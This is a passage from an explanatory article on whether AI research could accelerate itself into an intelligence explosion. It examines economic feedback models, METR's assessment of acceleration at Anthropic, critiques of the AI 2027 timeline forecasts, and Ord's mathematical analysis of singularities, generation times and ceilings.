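The history of automation is a reason to doubt that σ is 1 across the whole economy. Aghion and colleagues point out that if it were, growth and the share of income going to the owners of machines should both have risen as machines took over more tasks. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Yet by Jones and Tonetti's figures, which again come from ChatGPT, machines' share of business tasks rose from a third in 1950 to about four-fifths in 2023. This evidence isn't decisive, because people may have been inventing new tasks for themselves as quickly as they automated the old ones. But it suggests that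 crossing 13 per cent would not by itself set off an explosion.

### A singularity in six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. They assumed AI does all software research and 5 per cent of tasks everywhere else. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

With the rounded weights, software research contributes 1 to the condition, which alone would give only exponential growth. The 5 per cent elsewhere adds about 0.33, which makes the growth explosive. Three-quarters of that 0.33 comes from chip research. If the true weight of software were 0.7, well within the range of published estimates of r, the total would be only 1.03.

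With a total so close to 1, output might take many decades to reach infinity, according to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter article for general readers by the same four economists. They also call the six-year result a back-of-the-envelope calculation that leaves out bottlenecks, which they consider an important feature of the economics of AI.

They answer that AI could take over new tasks quickly enough to stay ahead of bottlenecks. If the share of research that people have to do halves every year, they can give each remaining task twice as much attention as the year before. The ceiling on total research then doubles every year if the tasks must go together in fixed proportions, and quadruples if σ is 0.5. A ceiling that rises at a constant rate allows only steady growth, as in Aghion and colleagues' second case. For growth to keep accelerating, each halving has to take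 less time than the last, or AI has to take over the final task by some definite date.

Davidson's group and Jones and Tonetti both find that explosive growth is possible with σ below 1 if automation goes far enough, although their headline results differ. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation also speeds up, because better machines help to produce the ideas that automate further tasks, but their estimates from past automation imply that this takes decades. Those estimates reflect machines that people designed separately for each job, such as combine harvesters and welding robots. A general AI system that learned many jobs at once could take over the remaining tasks much faster. If instead each remaining task needed its own long engineering effort, as driverless cars have, the historical pace would be a better guide.

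### Factory time

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* uses judgement, not measurement, to estimate how likely each loop is to keep AI progress accelerating by itself. Its estimates are about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for better chip technology, and 80 per cent for producing more chips. The loops that seem most likely to work are also the slowest, because they depend on physical construction.

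An algorithm that doubles efficiency doubles the AI workforce immediately, whereas a better chip design does nothing for the chips already in use. Suppose factories produce as many chips in a year as are already in use. If every factory could switch at once to a design that is twice as fast, total computing power would triple by the end of the year instead of doubling, a gain of only 50%. Even that gain would have to wait until somebody had adapted the factories or built new ones.

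80,000 Hours therefore expects the hardware loops to take 5 to 20 years, compared with months for software. AI could shorten this by designing factories and running the robots that build them, but people would first have to make the robots. The limit would then be how long a complete set of factories, power sources and robots takes to produce another. Nobody knows how short that could be. Fruit flies, as 80,000 Hours notes, can copy a brain and a tiny moving body in about a week, but no industrial system comes close.

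Chip supplies would still grow in the meantime. The four economists cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continued, the stock would grow more than fivefold during the 17 months of Chan and colleagues' estimate, even without help from automated researchers. Chips already on order would therefore give some relief to a software burst that ran short of compute, though probably not enough to keep up with a workforce doubling every few weeks.

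## Whether AI is already speeding up its own progress

Most of the models discussed so far describe a future in which AI does all or nearly all of the research. AI companies already use AI for part of this research, so a weaker form of the loop should be running now. If the loop is strong enough to accelerate progress on its own, the percentage growth rate of AI software should rise even when a company adds no staff, chips or funding. Real companies add all three every year, so researchers look for a growth rate that rises by more than these additions can explain.

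A high level of automation doesn't by itself show that AI is greatly speeding up its own progress. Suppose writing code takes a fifth of a research team's time and AI takes over all of it. If everything else takes as long as before, the team works 1.25 times as fast and stays at that pace, however good at coding AI becomes. But AI may already be contributing a lot even if progress only holds steady, because improvements get harder to find and a team of fixed size would otherwise be expected to slow down gradually.

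Fast progress doesn't show it either if more computing paid for the progress. A model trained with ten times as much computing should be better even if nobody has had a new idea. (If AI earned the money for the chips, that is the slower economic loop of the last section.)

Much of the evidence uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Past models trained with ten times as much compute have scored about 15 points higher. Exponential growth in training compute therefore appears as a straight line on the index, and progress is accelerating if scores rise by more points per year than before.

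### Loops drawn as a graph

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a set of quantities joined by arrows. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps produce the second. Each arrow's strength, called its elasticity, is the percentage by which the second quantity rises when the first rises by 1 per cent and nothing else changes.

In the basic version, better algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. Efficiency also affects the search directly, because past improvements make the next one harder or easier to find. So there are two paths from efficiency back to its own rate of improvement. Strengths multiply along a path, since a change passes through each arrow in turn, and the paths then add up. With people and compute fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

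direct effect + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → speed of improvement) > 1

The total on the left is the growth exponent p from the earlier sections, but here it can change as AI improves. Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up the search by 0.4 per cent. The path through capability then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises. If people have to check more of the work, and each 1 per cent of capability speeds up the search by only 0.3 per cent, the total falls to 0.9 and the growth rate declines.

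The paper predicts that AI will help with some parts of building a model much more than others, which could produce what it calls growth spurts. Suppose training has two necessary steps that each use half of the computing, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, the amount required for training would only halve. The total on the left could exceed 1 for a while, then fall back as the unimproved step came to use most of the computing.

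AI research might also accelerate while the rest of the economy barely changes. The feedback loop needs only narrow skills, such as improving code that a computer can score automatically. The broader abilities that make AI useful to everyone else could improve much more slowly.

### Fifteen per cent for each point

To test the condition against data, the economists rewrite it as three factors whose product must be greater than 1. One factor is r, the return to research, with computing here counted as part of research effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1.

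Another factor is how many index points better algorithms bring. They assume that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient help as much as 2.7 times the computing, which has been worth about 6.5 points. (The odd number is the mathematical constant e, which keeps the formula simple.)

The remaining factor is how much more research a company gets done for each extra point. For the product to exceed 1, this factor must be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the loop would be strong enough if switching to the newer model raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

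Nobody has measured this factor, so the economists estimate it from the past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The economists think fourfold is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself.

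The threshold is less certain than the comparison of 9 with 15 suggests. The estimates of algorithmic progress listed in the paper range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, partly because they cover different scales and stages of training. The table shows the threshold recalculated for each estimate, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Research gain needed per index point |
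|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the fastest estimate, 9 per cent per point would be enough. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

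The paper calls its calibration very rough. Companies don't publish how they divide their research spending, and outsiders have had little reliable data on training compute since 2024. The 6.5-point figure also depends on the assumption that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which conflicts with the evidence that the most valuable ones work best in large training runs.

The 9 per cent gain is an average over 16 points, whereas the condition depends on the gain from the next point. The economists expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues likewise think that productivity gains have not reached the level an intelligence explosion requires, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

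### What the companies report

AI companies' own figures show automation rising very quickly. Anthropic says AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. In September it said that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That share had been about 1 per cent early in the year. Chan and colleagues describe the work Claude leads as work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision.

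Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its Mythos Preview model beat the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This is more direct evidence about the loop than coding results are, because choosing what to try next is one of the tasks that might have stayed with people and slowed the rest of the work. But Anthropic selected and scored the test itself.

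OpenAI says that people use AI in nearly every part of the company, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's systems still need human help. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's research that experienced staff can finish in hours or days.

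The most striking figures are staff's own estimates of how much faster AI makes them. In October 2026, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. In an early 2026 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times.

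There are good reasons to distrust such answers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because of its sample size and question framing, and because people have difficulty judging their own gains. The October figures came from informal Slack polls, which METR also considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

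Even if the twelvefold figure is accurate, the company's research could have sped up by much less. Suppose staff account for a third of research effort and computing for the rest, and each can replace the other moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1). Twelve times as much work from the staff would then multiply total effort by only about 2.3. If staff output doubled between two models, total effort would rise by 26 per cent, which would meet the 15 per cent threshold only if the newer model scored less than about one and a half points higher.

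### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence of a change in pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

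They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends a good deal on the choices made in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the all-developer figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because its models are less closely fitted to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores are too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from that error.

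Much of the evidence for acceleration also comes from unreleased Anthropic models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a steady trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos. Anthropic had put the acceleration at about 1.7 before it included its newest internal models in the assessment. Three of these models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

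METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which had been the most obvious alternative explanation. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in May, Todd warned that Mythos was a single data point and that its scores might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain. METR's assessment weakens both objections because it covers several later models and checks the compute.

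Ruling out compute doesn't establish that AI was the cause. The assessors guess that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. They say this estimate is very uncertain, and that other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Staff told them that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although AI working fully autonomously may soon contribute more.

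Outsiders can't check that judgement. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but it leaves the public with a conclusion about cause and very little of the evidence for it. The assessment is also not fully independent of the paper on the 15 per cent threshold, since two of the economists who wrote it, including the lead author, work at METR.

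### From "not yet" to a declared threshold

Anthropic's public position on whether AI is speeding up its own progress changed within three months. The company's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In an August document, the company said that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document was less definite. There, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

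KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

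On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had now met the threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the filing is partly a forecast, so it adds less to METR's measurements than the word "met" suggests.

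Even a confirmed doubling in the speed of progress would not by itself show that the acceleration is self-sustaining. The policy compares the speed of progress with an earlier speed, whereas the condition in Cunningham and colleagues is that each improvement makes the next one come faster still.

### Trends in public data

Public benchmarks had already suggested an acceleration before METR's assessment, but one with a different cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

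The report attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People developed that method, and a new method can speed up progress without AI speeding up research. If the gain happened only once, the index would then follow a steeper straight line. Chan and colleagues describe the last few years of progress as rapid but largely steady, which is consistent with a one-time gain.

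METR's best-known measure is the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own progress, the doubling time of this length should in principle shorten, but measurements of the best models have become too imprecise to show this reliably. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a central estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model and an upper limit of over 20 hours, which METR attributed to too little test data. At a doubling time of 131 days, progress from the central estimate to the upper limit would take about nine months.

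Later models made this worse, because METR's test has so few long tasks. A test can't measure where a model starts to fail if the model succeeds at most of the hardest tasks. The result also depends on the success rate chosen. At 80 per cent success, the same Claude model managed tasks of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models, although its result at the lower success rate looked like a record.

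Data from outside the AI industry show even less acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. This is evidence against the idea that the whole economy has begun to accelerate, but not against a feedback loop inside AI companies, which needs only narrow capability.

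### Doubling the pace without running away

A feedback loop can double the pace of progress and still be too weak to keep it accelerating. Suppose hiring and chip purchases alone would make algorithmic efficiency grow at some steady rate, and the return to research is 1. AI adds to the research effort, which adds to growth, which improves the AI again. If each round adds a fraction x of the one before, the growth rate eventually settles at

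1/(1 − x)

times what it would have been without AI. Fermi's pile behaved this way before the operators pulled the rod out far enough.

A gain of 9 per cent per index point makes x about 0.56, so growth would settle at about 2.3 times the rate without AI. An x of 0.5 is enough to double the pace, so the estimate that the loop is below the threshold is compatible with the finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. The comparison is loose, because AI was already helping somewhat during METR's baseline period. If x rose to 0.9, growth would settle at ten times the rate without AI, and if x reached 1 or more, growth would never settle.

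Whether x is still rising therefore matters more than whether the pace has doubled. The case that it is rising has become stronger during 2026. AI leads more of the research and makes better research decisions, and over the same period at least one company's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute. The assessors saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but they were not confident, because their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more.

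The size of the change also surprised people who follow the subject closely. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 survey on whether a broader measure of AI progress would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) put it at 8 per cent.

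The evidence also fits a single rise to a faster but steady pace. Nobody has yet shown the rate climbing repeatedly, as it would in a runaway loop, and the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether it was still climbing in October. METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

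Some forecasts go well beyond this. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd's estimate that Claude could be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Todd extrapolates from only about half a year of growth in the share of work that Claude leads. AI probably took over the easier tasks first, so the rest may take longer. Even with full automation, progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 1.

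## What the infinity in the equations does and does not predict

If r stays above 1, the equation for automated research reaches infinity on a definite date. Most modellers, like Solomonoff, expect their equations to stop matching reality before then, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes growth will actually become infinite. The important question is therefore how much of the growth the equations predict correctly before they fail.

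### A good fit until near the end

As Sandberg argued, a model can be useful without holding for all time. Exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish well until they run short of food, and a curve that runs to infinity could be useful in the same way.

Suppose A starts at 1, grows at 10 per cent a year and has a growth exponent of 2, so it becomes infinite in year 10. Now add a ceiling of 1,000 that slows growth as A gets close to it:

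dA/dt = 0.1A²(1 − A/1,000)

The table shows when A reaches various levels with the ceiling, without it, and under ordinary exponential growth of 10 per cent a year.

| Level of A | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | year 9.00 | year 9.02 | year 23 |
| 100 | year 9.90 | year 9.95 | year 46 |
| 900 | year 9.99 | year 10.08 | year 68 |
| Infinite | year 10 | never | never |

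The curve without a ceiling is completely wrong about year 10. But its date for A reaching 100 is only 17 days too early, and its date for 900 is about a month too early, while the exponential is decades too late. Ord, citing the 2013 version of Sandberg's survey, thinks a model with a singularity can succeed in this way, provided it fits a substantial part of the growth better than equally simple models do. That part may last only a short time and still cover a huge rise in capability.

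The fit is this good only because the ceiling is far above the starting point. With a ceiling of 5, A would take 13 years to reach 4, instead of 7.5 years without a ceiling.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the power-law equation, any growth that keeps accelerating ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a result of choosing a power law. He replaces it with a general rule, in which f(A) can be any function of A:

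dA/dt = f(A)

The time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that whole range. If the integral is finite, A becomes infinite on a definite date. If the integral has no limit, A is finite on every date, however fast it grows. (The rule must also keep A rising all the way up, since growth stops at any level where f(A) is zero.)

Ord's main example is f(A) = A log A, which makes the percentage growth rate proportional to the logarithm of A, or roughly to its number of digits. As a result, A squares itself at regular intervals. If it starts at 10 and squares every year, it reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two and 100 million after three. After ten years it has 1,025 digits. It eventually overtakes every exponential but never becomes infinite.

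The next table compares four rules by how long each tenfold rise takes. Under each rule, the rise from 10 to 100 takes one year.

| f(A) proportional to | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | From 10 to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exponential) | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | never |
| A log A | 0.58 years | 0.42 years | 0.32 years | never |
| A (log A)² | 0.33 years | 0.17 years | 0.10 years | 2 years |
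| A² (hyperbolic) | 0.1 years | 0.01 years | 0.001 years | 1.1 years |

With A log A, the times shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit, like the design times in Moravec's borderline case.

Research could follow this rule if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from each other. Kurzweil preferred this form to a power law because it avoids the infinity, and he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

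The rule breaks easily, though. Slightly stronger feedback produces a singularity, and growth can easily fall below exponential if researchers duplicate each other's work or ideas get harder to find. Ord says he would treat this kind of growth as little more than an interesting footnote if improvement were continuous.

### One turn of the loop at a time

Improvements take time to feed back, but the equations so far treat feedback as immediate. If a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the volume rises in steps of that length. The steps are too short to notice, and a smooth curve describes the result well enough. In AI, one turn of the loop can take months. Ord calls the length of a turn the generation time, and argues that it largely determines whether a singularity is possible.

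Suppose every turn takes six months and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first two years. It passes 3 million after two and a half years and 10 trillion after three. But it never becomes infinite, even with larger finite gains, because only a finite number of turns happen before any date and each adds a finite amount. If the same feedback were continuous, A would become infinite after six months, when the version with turns has only reached 2.

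Suppose the first turn takes six months and each later turn takes half as long as the one before, but each adds only 1 to A. All the turns together take one year, so A becomes infinite by the end of it. After ten turns, A is 11 and less than nine hours of the year are left. The model becomes physically absurd by the 55th turn, which would have to take less than a nanosecond and would bring A to only 56.

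Ord proves that a singularity in this kind of model requires both generation times that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and gains that add up without limit.

He illustrates this with two extreme loops. In one, each turn multiplies A by 2^A, but the turns take times proportional to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Those times have no finite sum, so the loop never reaches infinity. In the other, the nth turn adds only 1/n to A and takes time proportional to 1/n^1.01. These times shrink very slightly faster and have a finite sum, so the loop reaches infinity.

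If both loops start at 1 and their first turn takes a month, the loop with the singularity has gained only about 65 after four years and becomes infinite after a little over eight. The loop without a singularity reaches a 620-digit number in about nine weeks. We can therefore know that a curve has a singularity and still know almost nothing about how fast it will grow in the next few years.

Forecasters often track doubling time, but it can't replace generation time here. In the example with six-month turns, A doubles every 17 days on average during the fifth turn and about every eight days during the sixth. The average keeps falling towards zero, but no singularity is possible because every turn still takes six months.

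AI companies make many improvements at once and adopt them at different times, so they don't advance in neat generations. Ord also considers a smooth equation in which the speed of progress depends on how capable AI was some time earlier, and any fixed delay rules out a singularity there too.

The infinity is also ruled out if each generation of AI takes at least some minimum time to develop, however short. Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the technology that prints today's chips could take decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model doesn't change.

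By default, he therefore expects a loop whose gains grow strongly enough from turn to turn to grow faster than exponentially but without a singularity. This makes the infinity less plausible, but a takeoff can still be fast. The loop with six-month turns has no singularity, but it still went from 1 to 10 trillion in three years.

### What a short record can show

If progress followed a power law, one accurate measurement of p would show whether it was heading for infinity. Ord argues that without that assumption, no measurement over a limited period can show this. Faster growth later can make up for a slow period now, and a process that is accelerating today can hit a barrier at a level nobody has reached.

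This limits what we can learn from the feedback condition Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure. Ord would count a total above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a total below 1 as some evidence against one. He would also look at how the total was changing, and how quickly and how far generation times could fall. He suggests governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times for the main stages of training.

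Rough measurements of AI capability add to the problem, because the long-run behaviour of these models changes completely at the borderline. If the true value is near the borderline, it will be extremely hard to tell from data which side it is on.

### When the infinity comes from the scale

A quantity can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Suppose a machine fails ten times in every thousand hours, and its engineers eliminate one of those ten failures each year. The failure rate falls in a straight line. The average time between failures, a standard engineering measure, rises from 100 hours to 200 after five years and 1,000 after nine, then becomes infinite after ten, when the machine stops failing. It follows the same curve as the hyperbolic column in the opening section's table.

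Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics. The equations in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole broke down at the hole's outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that the problem came from the coordinates he had used.

Many changes of scale don't affect whether progress has a singularity. If a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm. For example, measuring chess programs by odds instead of ratings doesn't change whether their progress has a singularity. The choice does matter when one measure can become infinite and the other can't, as with the time between failures, which has no upper limit, and the percentage of tasks completed correctly, which can't exceed 100%.

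METR's measure of task length is somewhat like the time between failures. Ord says that an infinite result would mean only that an AI could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly at any length. The AI might still be bad at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas, and another AI might solve much harder problems with less computation. He also doubts that such a measure would drive an explosion, because longer tasks don't by themselves speed up the feedback loop.

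### Infinite tasks in 2028

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) had a singularity in this measure. This well-known forecast supported AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. It estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer could do, but much faster and more cheaply.

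In one of their two methods, they extended METR's trend. They started from tasks that take a person 15 minutes, which the best public model could complete 80 per cent of the time, and assumed that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45 per cent chance, and Jurkovic 40 per cent, that the doublings would speed up even without AI helping with research. In that case, they assumed each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the last.

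The doubling times then add up to 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. Counting from March 2025, task length becomes infinite in December 2028, or earlier when the model includes AI speeding up research. In the power-law equation, p is only about 1.15. The table compares this rule with steady doubling and leaves out AI's help with research.

| Length of task | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
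|---|---|---|
| Six weeks (Jurkovic's threshold for a superhuman coder) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's threshold) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,000 years | 103 months | 41 months |
| Infinite | never | 45 months |

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who blogs under the pseudonym titotal, points out that the date of the infinity doesn't depend on the length of the tasks AI can do at the start. If AI could do only 15-nanosecond tasks in March 2025, a sixty-billionth of the real figure, the rule would take it to ten-year tasks in 45 months, compared with 37 months from the real figure. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from this starting point, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

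In a May 2025 update to the forecast, Lifland argued that anyone who assumes a much shorter starting length should also put a lower probability on the doublings speeding up. That is reasonable, but the program didn't make the adjustment automatically.

The date depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure, which the original model treated as exact. Lifland added some uncertainty to it in May. titotal also found a graph on the AI 2027 website whose caption gave the figure as 15 per cent, which would bring infinite tasks forward to September 2027. Lifland confirmed that the graph was a rough illustration and did not come from the model.

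titotal then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. One used the AI 2027 rule, with each doubling about 8 per cent quicker than the last, and the other was an accelerating curve with no singularity. They fitted the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one had reached infinity and the other had reached tasks of a few months. This is a practical case of Ord's point about short records.

The forecasters expected quicker doublings for two main reasons. METR's trend had been faster since 2024, though on few data points, and for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal replied that many curves speed up, so the recent trend was weak evidence for the forecasters' particular curve. He also thought long tasks might be especially hard for language models, because there are far fewer worked examples to learn from.

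The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agreed that many different curves fit the data, and accepted that a programming error had made the median forecast about nine months too early. Together, the corrections, including some prompted by another critic, moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30.

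But the group defended the accelerating curve and said it should have given that curve more than 45 per cent. METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take people, so an AI that could reliably do everything people can do, at any length, would have no upper limit on the scale. If AI ever gets that far, task length must become infinite at some date, which can never happen with steady doubling. The group doesn't expect the same of every measure, and gives the Epoch Capabilities Index as an exception.

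This is a good argument that an infinite task length would be less strange than it sounds, and it fits Ord's account of infinities that come from the scale. But it depends on what counts as success. METR grades AI on whether it completes a task, not on whether it does better than people, as the original forecast noted. If everyone fails more often at longer tasks, an AI could surpass people at every length and still have a finite score. Even if the score does become infinite, it doesn't follow that each doubling will be 10 per cent quicker than the last, and the date depends on that number.

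The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) still assumes that task length, a score on one test, should "eventually shoot to infinity", though users can choose steady doubling instead. Even when that score becomes infinite, AI's general ability in the model levels off at the limits of intelligence. The model puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier forecasts, mostly because it predicts less help from AI before then.

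### Ceilings and speed limits

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion. The highest is a limit on intelligence itself, since even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Another is physical resources, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars and expanding beyond it would be slow.

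Growth could also stop well below what physics allows. The best possible silicon chip might be much worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network might use computing power less efficiently than an undiscovered alternative. Training data may lack information that people rarely write down, such as the details of how a particular job works, so an AI could be very intelligent and still lack certain skills. The first self-improving systems might also have flaws that stop progress before it reaches any of these limits.

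An intelligence explosion might hit a ceiling before it produced a perfectly rational mind, which people sometimes assume would be the endpoint. The resulting AI could then be much less capable than such a mind, and two explosions that started from different systems could end at different levels.

There may also be a limit on how fast AI can improve, for instance if each generation takes some minimum time. Ord thinks it plausible that each turn of the loop would improve AI by a fixed percentage. An explosion would then have four phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the research, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, growth slows as AI approaches a ceiling.

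For example, suppose each turn doubles A, and the first four turns take eight, four, two and one months, after which turns can't get any shorter. A has risen 16-fold by month 15. If the turns had kept halving in length, A would have become infinite at month 16. Instead, it doubles every month, reaching about 65,000 times its starting level by month 27 and about a million times by month 31. The acceleration is over by month 15, and nearly all of the improvement comes later, during steady exponential growth.

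Ord argues that the difficulty of achieving infinite growth does not make automated research less dangerous. Even if AI only sped up progress tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of advances. AI would probably speed up the development of new capabilities more than safety research or society's ability to respond. If capability doubles every eight months, it rises by about 30 per cent during a three-month safety review. At ten times the pace, it rises more than thirteenfold in the same three months.
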